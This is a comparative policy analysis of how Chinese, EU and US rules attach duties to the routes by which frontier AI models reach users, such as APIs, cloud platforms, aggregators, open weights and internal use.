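# When AI rules attach to public services: how frontier capability reaches users through intermediaries in China, the EU and the US

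## How frontier models reach their users, and where law can attach

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most people use them through chatbots, but banks, software firms and app makers also use them through technical interfaces, cloud contracts and intermediaries. The companies that train the models also use them internally.

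A government that wants to limit the harm a model can do must choose where between developer and user to impose a duty. The harms that most concern regulators come from dangerous capabilities, meaning a model's ability to give serious help towards mass harm, such as biological weapons or major cyberattacks, or to act outside its operators' control. The model has these capabilities however a user reaches it, but the safeguards around them can differ a good deal between routes.

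### Seven routes from one model

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how it processes whatever a user sends. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The route from the training company to the end user can change who holds the weights, who runs the model, who can read the requests, and who knows the person making them.

| Route | Holds the weights | Runs the model | Can read the requests | Knows the user |
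|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Developer's API | Developer | Developer | Customer; developer, unless it has waived storage | Customer; the developer knows only the customer |
| Cloud platform | Developer, often with a copy on the cloud's machines | Cloud or developer, by contract | Cloud, developer or both | Cloud knows the customer |
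| Another firm's app | Developer or its cloud | Developer or its cloud | App maker; sometimes the developer | App maker, if anyone |
| Aggregator or reseller | Developer or a hosting firm | Whichever firm receives the request | That firm; sometimes the middleman | Middleman knows its account holder |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Customer, or a host it hires | Customer | Customer |
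| Internal use | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

The simple case is the developer's own app, where one company trains and runs the model, receives every message and manages the accounts. That company can also ask users who they are. OpenAI's European privacy policy, for example, lists information that establishes a user's identity or age among the data it may collect.

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model that runs on someone else's servers. The customer receives the model's responses but not its weights. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and those logs may include prompts and responses. Customers that OpenAI approves can have their content excluded from the logs, which is called zero data retention, but they then become responsible for ensuring that their own users follow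 OpenAI's policies. The developer therefore knows which company holds the account but may know very little about that company's users.

A cloud platform rents out computing power and, increasingly, other companies' models. Google Cloud, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude and the models of the French developer Mistral. Customers send their requests to Google and don't have to set up servers. Much of the attraction is administrative, because a company that already has a cloud account can use it to sign in, pay and control which staff get access. Microsoft advertises Claude on Azure in these terms. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists Adobe among the buyers of models on Google's cloud, and three Chinese companies, Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent, among the significant buyers on Microsoft's.

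A cloud customer's contract determines who runs the model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares two ways for Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers to use Claude. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the model on its own infrastructure and processes the prompts. In Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic does both, and AWS handles sign-in, access control and billing. Microsoft's version falls in between because the computing happens in Azure, but Anthropic operates the model and processes the data.

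Who can see users' requests also varies, even for a single model. AWS stores all Bedrock traffic to Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review traffic that automated classifiers flag. It shares none of this data with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Google Cloud also logs Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, but its customers must agree to share the data with Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reported that automatic safeguards on Azure can flag Claude traffic for review by Anthropic's safety team.

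Companies also change these terms quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let their prompts and outputs go to Anthropic when Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026. AWS's *Data retention* now describes that setting as a legacy mode that sends nothing to the developer. A regulator asking which company receives the records would therefore get the opposite answer today from the one given in June.

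Many people use a frontier model through an app that another firm has built on the developer's API, without dealing with the developer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, places such firms at the boundary between AI systems and the public, where they shape how people see and use a model while depending on others to supply it. The search company DuckDuckGo, for example, offers paying subscribers GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, among other models, through its chat service, Duck.ai. According to DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, the company removes the IP address and other personal metadata before passing a question on, so OpenAI and Anthropic receive requests that seem to come from DuckDuckGo itself. By default DuckDuckGo keeps no record of the chats, and the developers have agreed to delete prompts once they have replied, so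 ordinarily no company holds a record linking a question to a person. Anthropic may, however, keep chats where it needs to combat malicious use.

Some app makers also alter the model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on specialised data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as joint production, in which the developer supplies the base model and computing infrastructure, and the downstream firm supplies data and expertise. Its examples include two firms that tuned OpenAI models on their own legal data. If a tuned model turns out to be dangerous, it may be hard to tell whether the developer or the downstream firm caused the danger.

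An aggregator puts many models behind one interface and forwards each request to a company that runs the chosen model. A reseller buys access and sells it on under its own account, so the developer sees the reseller as its customer. OpenRouter, a large aggregator, handled 250 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) in the last full week of November 2026, up from 5.4 trillion in the first week of December 2025. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) counts 131 companies running models behind its interface. OpenRouter stores data about each request, such as its length, but stores the text only if the customer opts in or an exception for abuse applies. Each company behind the interface has its own policy on what it keeps. A request can also pass through several intermediaries, for example from an app to an aggregator to a cloud provider.

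When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download and run it. A customer that does so buys no service from the developer, as *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out, although the same model may also be sold as a hosted service, as Alibaba's Qwen is. Ordinary hardware can be enough, even for a large model. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, and it has 816 billion parameters but runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, according to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*. Some buyers want open weights because they can use the model without the developer's involvement. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends open weights to governments because no vendor can withdraw them and an agency can adapt them on machines cut off from any network. The same independence means that the developer cannot be relied on to notice misuse.

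Open models have tended to trail the best closed ones. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) found that developers released weights late, or only for older or lighter versions. Meta still kept its frontier model, Muse Wonder, closed, and gave away Muse Spark Open three days later. But open-weight models are widely used. They handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of November 23, 2026, although closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. OpenRouter is only part of the market. Most of those open-weight tokens ran on the servers of hosting companies, which a regulator could at least find.

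Internal use is the shortest route, since the model never leaves the company that trained it. Staff, and agents that run with little supervision, use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Anthropic calls this last use "closing the loop". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) takes it to be the company's core business plan. The developer has complete information about internal use, and outsiders have only what it discloses.

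### What a rule has to settle

The perimeter of a rule is the set of actors and activities it binds. To draw one, a legislator must decide whom the rule binds, which event triggers the duty, and what the bound party must then do. The trigger can be opening a chatbot to the public, selling a model for the first time, finishing a training run, or giving a foreign customer access.

Debate about regulating frontier AI has mostly concerned whom the rules should bind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the design problem as matching entities to obligations, and names thresholds as the standard tool. The usual threshold is the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and an executive order by President Biden, since revoked by his successor, set it at 10²⁶. Such a threshold determines which models are covered but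 not when the duties start, and a model above it may stay inside a company for months before anyone else uses it.

Researchers also disagree about what to regulate. The part of the EU's AI Act that deals with frontier AI covers models and not the systems built on them, so its reach depends heavily on what counts as a general-purpose model, a question that *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raises. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the model is a poor target for regulation, because developers update their models constantly and now add much of the capability after the main training run. It favors regulating the company instead, but acknowledges that this risks regulatory capture, in which the regulated firms come to steer their regulator.

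What triggers a rule matters just as much. Suppose a rule requires any company that opens a generative AI service to the public to test and register it first. The rule covers the developer's own chatbot, which the developer is well placed to test. It also covers an app built on the API, but there the app maker must do the testing and registration. The rule doesn't cover a bank that gives its staff the same model through a cloud contract, because the bank hasn't opened a service to the public. Nor does it cover a company that downloads the weights for its own work, or a developer that keeps its model in-house. If an aggregator has both a public chat page and an API, the rule covers only the chat page.

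In this example, it is unclear whether an API counts as a service to the public if anyone with an email address and a payment card can use it, as is the case with many APIs. If a legislator counts such APIs, the rule misses only negotiated contracts, private installations and internal use. If not, the rule applies when a person uses a model through a chat window but not when they use the same model by writing ten lines of code.

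### Three claims inside one thesis

A common worry is that tying AI rules to public services moves frontier capability to other routes that oversight does not reach. This worry combines three claims, any of which can be true while the others are false.

Diversion is the claim that firms choose uncovered routes because of the rule. That cause is hard to establish, because businesses pay well and a developer may sell to them for the revenue, with or without a rule. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November 2026 that most of the company's revenue now comes from sales to businesses, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备*. OpenAI's home market has no registration rule for public chatbots, so such a rule can hardly explain the pattern. Diversion might also do little harm where it occurs, if the developer has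 already tested the model and continues to monitor how customers use it.

Another claim is that duties fall on firms unable to perform them, which can happen without any diversion. An app maker that has never held a model's weights can send the model test questions, but it can't examine the training data or test the model with its safeguards removed. It also may not employ anyone who could judge whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous. If the law makes that firm responsible for dangerous capabilities, the firm will probably produce paperwork instead of testing for them properly.

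Intermediaries can make it harder for regulators to find out what users are doing, because regulators seldom watch users directly and depend on company records, which intermediaries scatter. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), harmful intent may become clear only when several interactions are viewed together, and bad actors may probe safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across accounts. Such patterns would be harder to find if an app pooled thousands of people under one name, or if an aggregator spread one person's requests over several companies. But an intermediary can also know its users better than the developer would. For example, a bank knows the names of the employees who use its tools, while the provider of a free chatbot may have only an email address.

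### Four designs

Four existing legal designs use different triggers. China binds anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public and requires them to file the service with the authorities. The European Union binds the company that places a general-purpose model on its market, through any channel, and adds duties for the riskiest models. US state laws, including California's, bind large developers as companies and require them to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. US federal measures apply to access itself. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic cited an export-control directive when it asked AWS to cut off every user of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. AWS disclosed the request on June 12, three days after the models became available there, according to InfoQ.

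## The case for regulating services offered to the public: China

China's main rule on generative AI applies when a company offers a service to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Under the Measures, a company may train a model of any size and use it internally without notifying anyone. Once it offers the model to the public in mainland China, it is responsible for the content the model generates and usually has to file the service with the authorities.

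### From the April draft to the July text

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI services on April 11, 2023 and took comments until May 10. It approved a final version on May 23, less than two weeks after comments closed, according to the preamble to its *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). The CAC had written the draft alone, but the ministries responsible for science, industry and economic planning also signed the July text, and much of their work is to promote the technology.

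English translations of both versions exist. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated the draft, and a public database of AI laws holds the final text as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They differ most on these points:

| Matter | April draft | July text |
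|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No express exemption | Exempt if the organisation offers no service to the mainland public |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every public service, before launch | Services able to influence opinion or mobilise people |
| APIs | Supplier answers for generated content as its producer | Named in the definition of a provider |
| Users' real names | Provider must collect them | No such duty |
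| Unlawful output | Provider must retrain the model within three months | Provider must correct the model and report, with no deadline |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Warnings and correction orders, then suspension or termination plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and correction orders, then suspension, with no fine |

How much the scope narrowed depends on how the draft is read. Huang and colleagues read it as applying to "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" as well as to public services. But the Chinese sentence can also mean that the rule binds only those who develop or use such products to serve the public. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) takes this second reading, and Inside Privacy's *China proposes draft measures to regulate generative AI* (2023)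 also describes the draft as covering services provided to the public. On this reading, the draft never covered a laboratory that served nobody outside it, and the July text only made that explicit.

Making the exemption explicit was still valuable. Article 2 now exempts companies, research institutes, industry associations and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展*, an analysis for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, thought this would relieve developers at the research stage and reassure companies that wanted AI for their own work. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, wrote on the day of publication that the clause opened business opportunities for services that don't face the public.

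PwC also concluded that the July text covers only direct provision to the public, whereas the draft had covered indirect provision too. That is hard to reconcile with how the two texts treat APIs. The draft made a company responsible if it supplied an API that others used to generate content, and Article 22 of the final text also mentions APIs. The drafters retreated more clearly on the rule about users' identities. 段 and colleagues suggest that they dropped it partly because chatbots converse with users rather than publish to an audience, and partly because a company supplying a model through an API could hardly carry out the checks. If 段 and colleagues are right, the drafters met the problem of intermediaries in 2023 and responded by removing the duty.

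### Who counts as the public

Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that offers generative AI services, including "through programmable interfaces and other means". But Article 2 defines generative AI services as services to the mainland public, so an API supplier is a provider only if its API serves "the public", a term the Measures do not define.

The Measures can be read as including businesses in "the public" or as leaving them out. Article 22 describes users as organisations and individuals, which suggests that a business can be part of the public. The exemption in Article 2 suggests that the drafters wanted to leave business use alone, although it protects the company that uses a model and doesn't mention the company that sold it. Ashurst's *New Generative AI Measures in China* found it unclear whether the public means only consumers or also businesses. PwC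 thought the list of exempt bodies seemed redundant, since anyone who doesn't serve the public is outside the Measures anyway. It guessed that the list might leave room for separate rules on those bodies later.

Two other Han Kun lawyers, 解 and 赵 (2023), argue in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a sale to a business isn't automatically exempt. If the business uses the model to serve an open-ended group of people, for instance in a customer-service product, the authorities may well treat the supplier as serving the public. A test version may also count as a service to the public once it has enough testers. A firm that puts its own interface on somebody else's model can be a provider in its own right.

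This was lawyers' advice from the month the Measures took effect, not a ruling. But it fits the registration procedure the CAC has since created specifically for apps that call another company's model. By the same reasoning, an API that anyone with a payment card can use probably serves the public, while a negotiated contract for a company's own staff probably doesn't.

The same test applies to foreign services. If one breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies take technical measures against it, which 段 and colleagues expect to mean blocking websites and apps. They add that a Chinese company that builds a foreign model into its own public product is itself liable. App stores had begun to act before the Measures took effect. 解 and 赵 recount that on July 31, 2023, a leading store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, citing earlier rules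 on synthetic media and a missing licence.

### Filing and registration

Article 17 requires services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. The Measures don't define this phrase. 解 and 赵 interpret it using a 2018 regulation that lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video and other channels where the public can express opinions. They advise reading the phrase broadly, because a service may qualify just by being open to unspecified users. A public chatbot will therefore nearly always need to file.

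Two procedures are called filing. The older one, algorithm filing, comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. A company first submits information about itself, including how it has organised responsibility for the safety of its algorithms. It then submits descriptions of the algorithm and the product, along with its own risk assessment. The CAC has thirty working days to respond, but when 解 and 赵 wrote, requests for missing material usually stretched the process to two or three months. The CAC then publishes the accepted filings in batches.

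The newer procedure concerns the generative AI service itself. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes the current duty as a security assessment plus either filing or registration. A company that offers its own model files with the CAC. A company whose app directly calls a model already on file, through an API or similar means, registers with the local internet office. MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) reported both tracks in July 2025. By November 1, 2025, there were 611 filed services and 306 registered apps, according to GMT8 Press' *73 new generative AI services have been filed* (2025). Registration is lighter because the app maker can rely on the developer's filing, which is not possible if the model is unfiled.

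解 and 赵 found that the security assessment examined a company's structure, staffing, data security, account management and content review. In 2023 the police and the industry ministry ran their own assessments alongside the CAC's, so one service might have to satisfy several agencies.

In practice, filing has come to work more like a licence than a notification, because distributors check for it. The 2022 rules let a company file an algorithm up to ten working days after launch, and Jia and Wang noticed that the July text no longer expressly required companies to finish the procedure before serving the public. But Huawei's app store now has a special review of generative AI filings, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest. The store added the review during a national campaign that began in April 2026 and targeted missing filings, among other things. In the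 campaign's first stage, the authorities took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products.

China's rules for public AI services apply wherever the model runs. In July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven AI services that run on phones, including those of Apple, Samsung and Huawei. These services can work without sending a request to any server, but they are still offered to the public, because millions of people can buy the phones.

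### One model, four customers

Take a company in Hangzhou that has trained one strong model and sells it in four ways.

The rules are easiest to apply when a company offers its own chatbot to the public. The company carries out the security assessment and files the service. It signs agreements with registered users, labels images and video, and runs a complaints channel. When it finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

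The developer also sells API access to the maker of a homework app. The app maker serves the public, so it is a provider and registers the app locally. The developer is probably a provider too, since Ashurst reads the definition as covering both the supplier of the underlying technology and the firm that builds on it through an API. Under the separate rules on synthetic media, firms that give technical support to such services must also file their algorithms. Both companies are therefore responsible for the same output, and the Measures don't divide the work between them.

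A bank that buys a model so that its staff can summarise loan files is exempt, and on 解 and 赵's approach the developer probably has no duties for this sale, because nobody outside the bank uses the model. If the bank later puts the model behind the chat window on its website, it is serving the public and the duties apply, although the model's capabilities have not changed.

The bank is still subject to other laws despite the exemption. In *企业使用者视角下*, the Han Kun lawyer 李 (2025) advises companies to ask first whether the AI comes from outside China, because a foreign model can raise questions about sending data abroad. This can be hard to determine because Chinese rules set no clear standard for where a model comes from. The bank may also ask its supplier for a filing that the law doesn't require. 解 and 赵 expected filing to become a condition of sale in finance, telecoms and medicine. If they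 were right, business contracts impose some of the same requirements as the rule for public services.

Lastly, the company opens a chatbot for users in Brazil. Under Article 2, the Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they require no filing for this one. A user in São Paulo can use the same model without the Chinese safeguards, unless the developer keeps them or Brazilian law requires its own.

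### Why attach the duty to the service

The official explanation of the Measures, available in the Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists the dangers the drafters had in mind: false information, misuse of personal information, weak data security, and bias. Most of these harms occur only when a model has users. A rumour invented by a model can reach millions of people in an afternoon through a popular app, but it misleads nobody if it stays on a laboratory's server. A company that uses the model internally also has an interest in checking its answers, and managers who can do so.

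Political control is also part of the design. Article 4 requires generated content to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and forbids incitement to subvert the state. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, where a platform might otherwise have blamed its users. Even if one objects to this aim, regulating services offered to the public suits it, because a government that wants to control what the public reads has much more reason to regulate those services than a bank's loan files.

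The economic argument may have mattered more to the ministries that joined in July. The Measures provide for "tolerant and cautious" oversight and encourage work on chips, algorithms and shared training data. 段 and colleagues connect this to American restrictions on advanced chips, which had made it harder for Chinese firms to get computing power. The legal scholar Wang Liming went further and argued that China's greatest danger was falling behind technologically. On that view, a duty on every training run would burden developers heavily and prevent little of the harm on the official list.

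Public services are also easy to supervise. An official can download an app, question it, and order an app store to remove it, while inspecting a training run requires access to the company and inspectors with technical expertise. The same model can be harmless in a translation app and risky in a medical one, so Article 16 lets ministries write further rules for their own fields.

I find no weak link in this argument as long as the harm travels through an audience.

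Dangerous capabilities are different. The harm still arises when a model is used, as the drafters supposed, but someone who wants help with a pathogen or a cyberattack needs only private access to a capable model.

### Objections and replies

The Measures can therefore miss a dangerous model that a company uses internally or sells under private contracts. Defenders can reply that such a model is exempt only from the Measures. China's cybersecurity and data laws still apply, and since March 2026 a trial ethics review regime has covered AI research and development at universities, institutes and companies. 解 and colleagues list three kinds of project that need a second review by outside experts: human-machine systems that strongly affect emotions or health, algorithms that can guide public attitudes, and highly autonomous decision systems for safety-sensitive settings.

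This reply is partly convincing, because Chinese law can apply to a model before anyone offers it to the public. But an institution's own ethics committee does the first review, and a general-purpose model that could help design a weapon doesn't obviously fall into any of the three categories.

Article 17 has a related weakness because it sorts services by their influence on opinion. A chemistry tool for a small group of specialists could be far more dangerous than a popular chatbot yet have no influence on opinion. The broad reading of the phrase reduces this problem, since any general chatbot open to everyone will have to file, whatever else it can do, but it doesn't help with the specialist tool if access is closed.

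App makers have a more practical complaint, which is that a firm using a model only through an API usually cannot meet two of the duties in the Measures. Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to correct the model through further training, and Article 19 requires it to explain its training data to inspectors on request. The registration track partly addresses this complaint by letting app makers rely on a model that the CAC has already reviewed. This simplifies the entry procedure but does not change their duties under the Measures.

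Some Chinese scholars would change the duties. 秦 (2024) argues in *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径* that the Measures rest on ideas from an earlier generation of AI and don't yet fit an industry in which one large model supports many applications. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan is among those who favour separate duties for models, services and applications. She was also among the main drafters of a Chinese standard on generative AI safety, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

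Under a layered scheme, the developer could answer for training data and the model's behaviour, the service operator for accounts and complaints, and the app maker for risks in its own field. Each firm would have duties it can perform. Whether the scheme would address dangerous capabilities depends on what the law requires of the developer. Some versions would give developers more room to experiment and shift scrutiny to firms downstream, which would not close the gap.

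Companies also complain that they can't tell whether their services count as offered to the public. The vague term lets the regulator apply the rule to companies that draft contracts to avoid it. But cautious firms may file when they don't need to, or hold back a product that the law would allow.

### The law in 2026

China's newer rules still mostly apply to services offered to the public. The interim measures on human-like interactive services, in force since July 15, 2026, cover services that offer the mainland public continuing emotional interaction with a simulated personality, such as AI companions. They do not cover ordinary customer service, question answering or work assistants. Providers must carry out a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The American and European thresholds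 for frontier models are instead based on the computation used in training.

Other rules extend duties beyond the service provider. Since September 2025, platforms that distribute AI-generated content have had labelling duties alongside the companies that generate it, and app stores must check whether an app generates such content and labels it properly. A draft rule from April 2026 on digital humans, such as virtual presenters, would also bind people who use the service to put one on screen. It too would apply only to services for the mainland public.

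A general AI law could change what China's rules cover, but China doesn't have one yet. The State Council, China's cabinet, put such a law on its legislative plan in 2023. On July 31, 2026, the state planning agency promised to speed up the work, as Merits & Tree reported, and China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) described the same intention that month. In November, the national legislature's standing committee ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization and adopted laws on subjects including cross-border corruption and Antarctica. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no general AI law among them.

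The trade ministry may depart further from the 2023 design. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai took part, according to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). The talks covered closed and open models, including unreleased ones, and officials considered treating leaks or theft of the technology as a national security offence, as Fortune (2026) relayed. Such a rule would apply to the Brazilian chatbot in the example above, and perhaps to a model that had never left the developer's servers.

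Trivium's analysts think Beijing wants the same kind of control over access to its most capable models that Washington has. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* points out that limits could undermine China's promotion of its open models as a development tool for poorer countries. Reuters reported discussions about limits but no decision. Ten days after the Reuters report, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the largest open-source model in the world.

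## The case for regulating the model when it enters the market: the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its rules for general-purpose models once a developer supplies a model on the European market, whether or not the public can use it. A developer that sells its model to a single bank in Frankfurt takes on the same duties as one that offers a chatbot to the public. The developer normally keeps those duties when people use the model through another firm's app.

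### Models and systems

The Act distinguishes an AI model, the product of training, from an AI system, such as a chatbot or a program for sorting job applications, which somebody builds around a model. Each has its own rules and its own "provider". According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, a provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The provider may charge for the product or give it away, and may be based anywhere in the world.

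A downstream provider is a firm that builds a system on a model, usually one made by another company. For example, when DuckDuckGo offers OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol to Europeans through Duck.ai, OpenAI is the model provider and DuckDuckGo is the system provider.

According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the EU defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into various downstream systems. That is hard to measure, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, set a rough test in its July 2025 guidelines. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

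This threshold is low. The Commission equates it with a model of about one billion parameters trained on a large dataset, far smaller than Meta's Muse Spark Open. An earlier draft set the threshold ten times lower, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields. The rules exclude a model that only transcribes speech, however much computation its training took, but they cover a model below the threshold if it is competent at many different things.

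The Act sets a second threshold, a hundred times higher, at 10²⁵ training operations. It presumes that a model above this threshold matches the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the harms this term covers, including chemical and biological incidents, offensive cyber operations and loss of control over AI. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so a notification may be due while the model is still in training.

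All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to downstream firms, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of open-source models get some relief from these duties. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it, including with adversarial methods, and reduce the risks it finds. The provider must report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in another way that satisfies the Commission.

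### Nine ways onto the market

"Placing on the market" means supplying a model in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The guidelines give nine examples, which Freshfields sets out in full. A developer places a model on the market if it first supplies the model through an API, a cloud service, a software package or a public repository, as a physical copy, or by copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. Building the model into a web chatbot or a mobile app also counts. The ninth example is using the model in internal processes, but only if those processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights in the Union.

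Suppose the Hangzhou company from the Chinese example moves its business to Europe. Its chatbot would trigger the Act, as it triggered the Chinese Measures. But so would its API contract with the maker of the homework app, or its sale to a bank whose staff summarise loan files, even if that were its only customer in Europe. Only the chatbot for Brazil would fall outside the Act, because nobody has supplied anything on the Union market.

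A developer therefore can't avoid the model rules by selling only to businesses or to a few large customers. It also can't restart the process with each update. Freshfields explains that the Commission treats a model as the same model from its first large pre-training run until the end of its use, unless another firm changes it significantly.

### Who answers in a chain of firms

The guidelines also settle which firm is the model's provider when several are involved.

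| What happens | Who is the model's provider |
|---|---|
| The developer puts the model in its own product and offers it in the Union | The developer |
| The developer first supplies the model to a firm in the Union, which builds a system on it | The developer; the other firm is the system's provider |
| The developer first supplies it to a firm outside the Union, which launches a system in the Union | The developer |
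| The same, but the developer has clearly excluded use in the Union | The firm that launches the system |
| Another firm modifies the model with more than a third of its original training computation | The modifying firm, for its modification |

In the third case, a customer's decision can make a developer a provider in Europe. If the developer has sold access only in Canada, but a Canadian customer brings an app built on the model to Europe, the model enters the European market at that point, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A developer that wants to avoid this has to explicitly rule out European use.

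The rule on modification exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model. For example, if a legal-software company fine-tunes a model on court decisions, and the model was originally trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the company becomes a provider only if its fine-tuning uses more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That much training would be enough to put a new model above the systemic-risk threshold. Even then, the company has to document only its changes and new training data.

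Developers often keep their training figures secret. Freshfields explains that if the modifying firm doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the firm uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The legal-software company's limit would then be one-sixth of what it would be if the company knew the true figure, so it has a good reason to ask the developer for it.

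Developers must also give downstream firms information without waiting for a request. According to the Commission, this includes the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, technical specifications, instructions for integration, and the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected it. This information helps firms build a working product and comply with the law, but it doesn't include the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. An app maker may therefore not know whether the model can help a user work with a dangerous pathogen.

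A downstream firm that doesn't get the information it is owed can complain to the European Commission under Article 89(2). The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks for reasons and, where possible, evidence. Complainants must identify themselves, which may deter a small firm that depends on the developer for its product.

### A model that was not meant for Europe

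The fourth row of the table is the awkward case. A hypothetical Californian developer has trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, has never supplied it in the EU, and clearly forbids European use in its contracts. It sells API access to a Toronto company, which builds a chemistry tutor and launches it in German app stores.

The developer may notice the breach of contract and cut the customer off. If it doesn't, then under the guidelines the model has entered the Union market and the Toronto company is its provider. Because training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks, and secure both the model and the machines it runs on. The company rents access by the request and may not know how much computation the training took, even though that amount triggers most of these duties.

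The company could do part of the evaluation itself. It can send the model thousands of questions about dangerous chemistry, try to get around its refusals, and test how it behaves inside the app. These tests may be quite informative about what the app's own users can get from the model, because they reach it by the same route. But the company can't test the model with its safeguards removed, or train it further to find out what it can do with more effort. The developer might also mistake a burst of questions about nerve agents for an attack and suspend the company's account.

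Other duties are even harder for the Toronto company to meet. The technical documentation must describe the model's architecture, training process and energy consumption, which only the developer knows. The company also can't protect weights stored in a Californian data centre. It could ask the developer to share its test results and give security guarantees, but a developer that has excluded Europe to avoid these duties has little reason to agree.

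The Commission has strong powers to inspect models, but it runs into the same difficulty. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can require a provider to open up its source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and to give evaluators at least the access its employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't watch the test. These powers all apply to the provider, which in this example is in Toronto and accesses the model through an API key.

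The Commission can remove the app. In urgent cases it may order interim measures on a preliminary finding of infringement, including keeping the model off the market. The rule would thus protect Europeans from this particular product without revealing anything about the model. It also gives the Toronto company a strong reason to stay out of Europe unless the developer will support the launch, which may be the rule's most useful effect.

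The legal basis is uncertain too. The Act defines a provider as a firm that develops a model or has one developed, and the Toronto company did neither, since it bought a standard product. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court might decide that the developer remained responsible, especially if the developer knew about the German launch and kept collecting fees.

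### Why bind the model's provider

The exclusion case is an unusual gap in the law. Ordinarily, the duty falls on the developer, which can run the tests that the Toronto company couldn't. If the law put the same duty on every firm that builds on a model, thousands of app makers would run similar, mostly superficial tests, and none of them could correct a fault in the model itself.

Because the EU regulates the model when it enters the market, a developer also gains no advantage under the model rules by moving from a public chatbot to negotiated business contracts. In China, the same move may free the developer from the filing duty.

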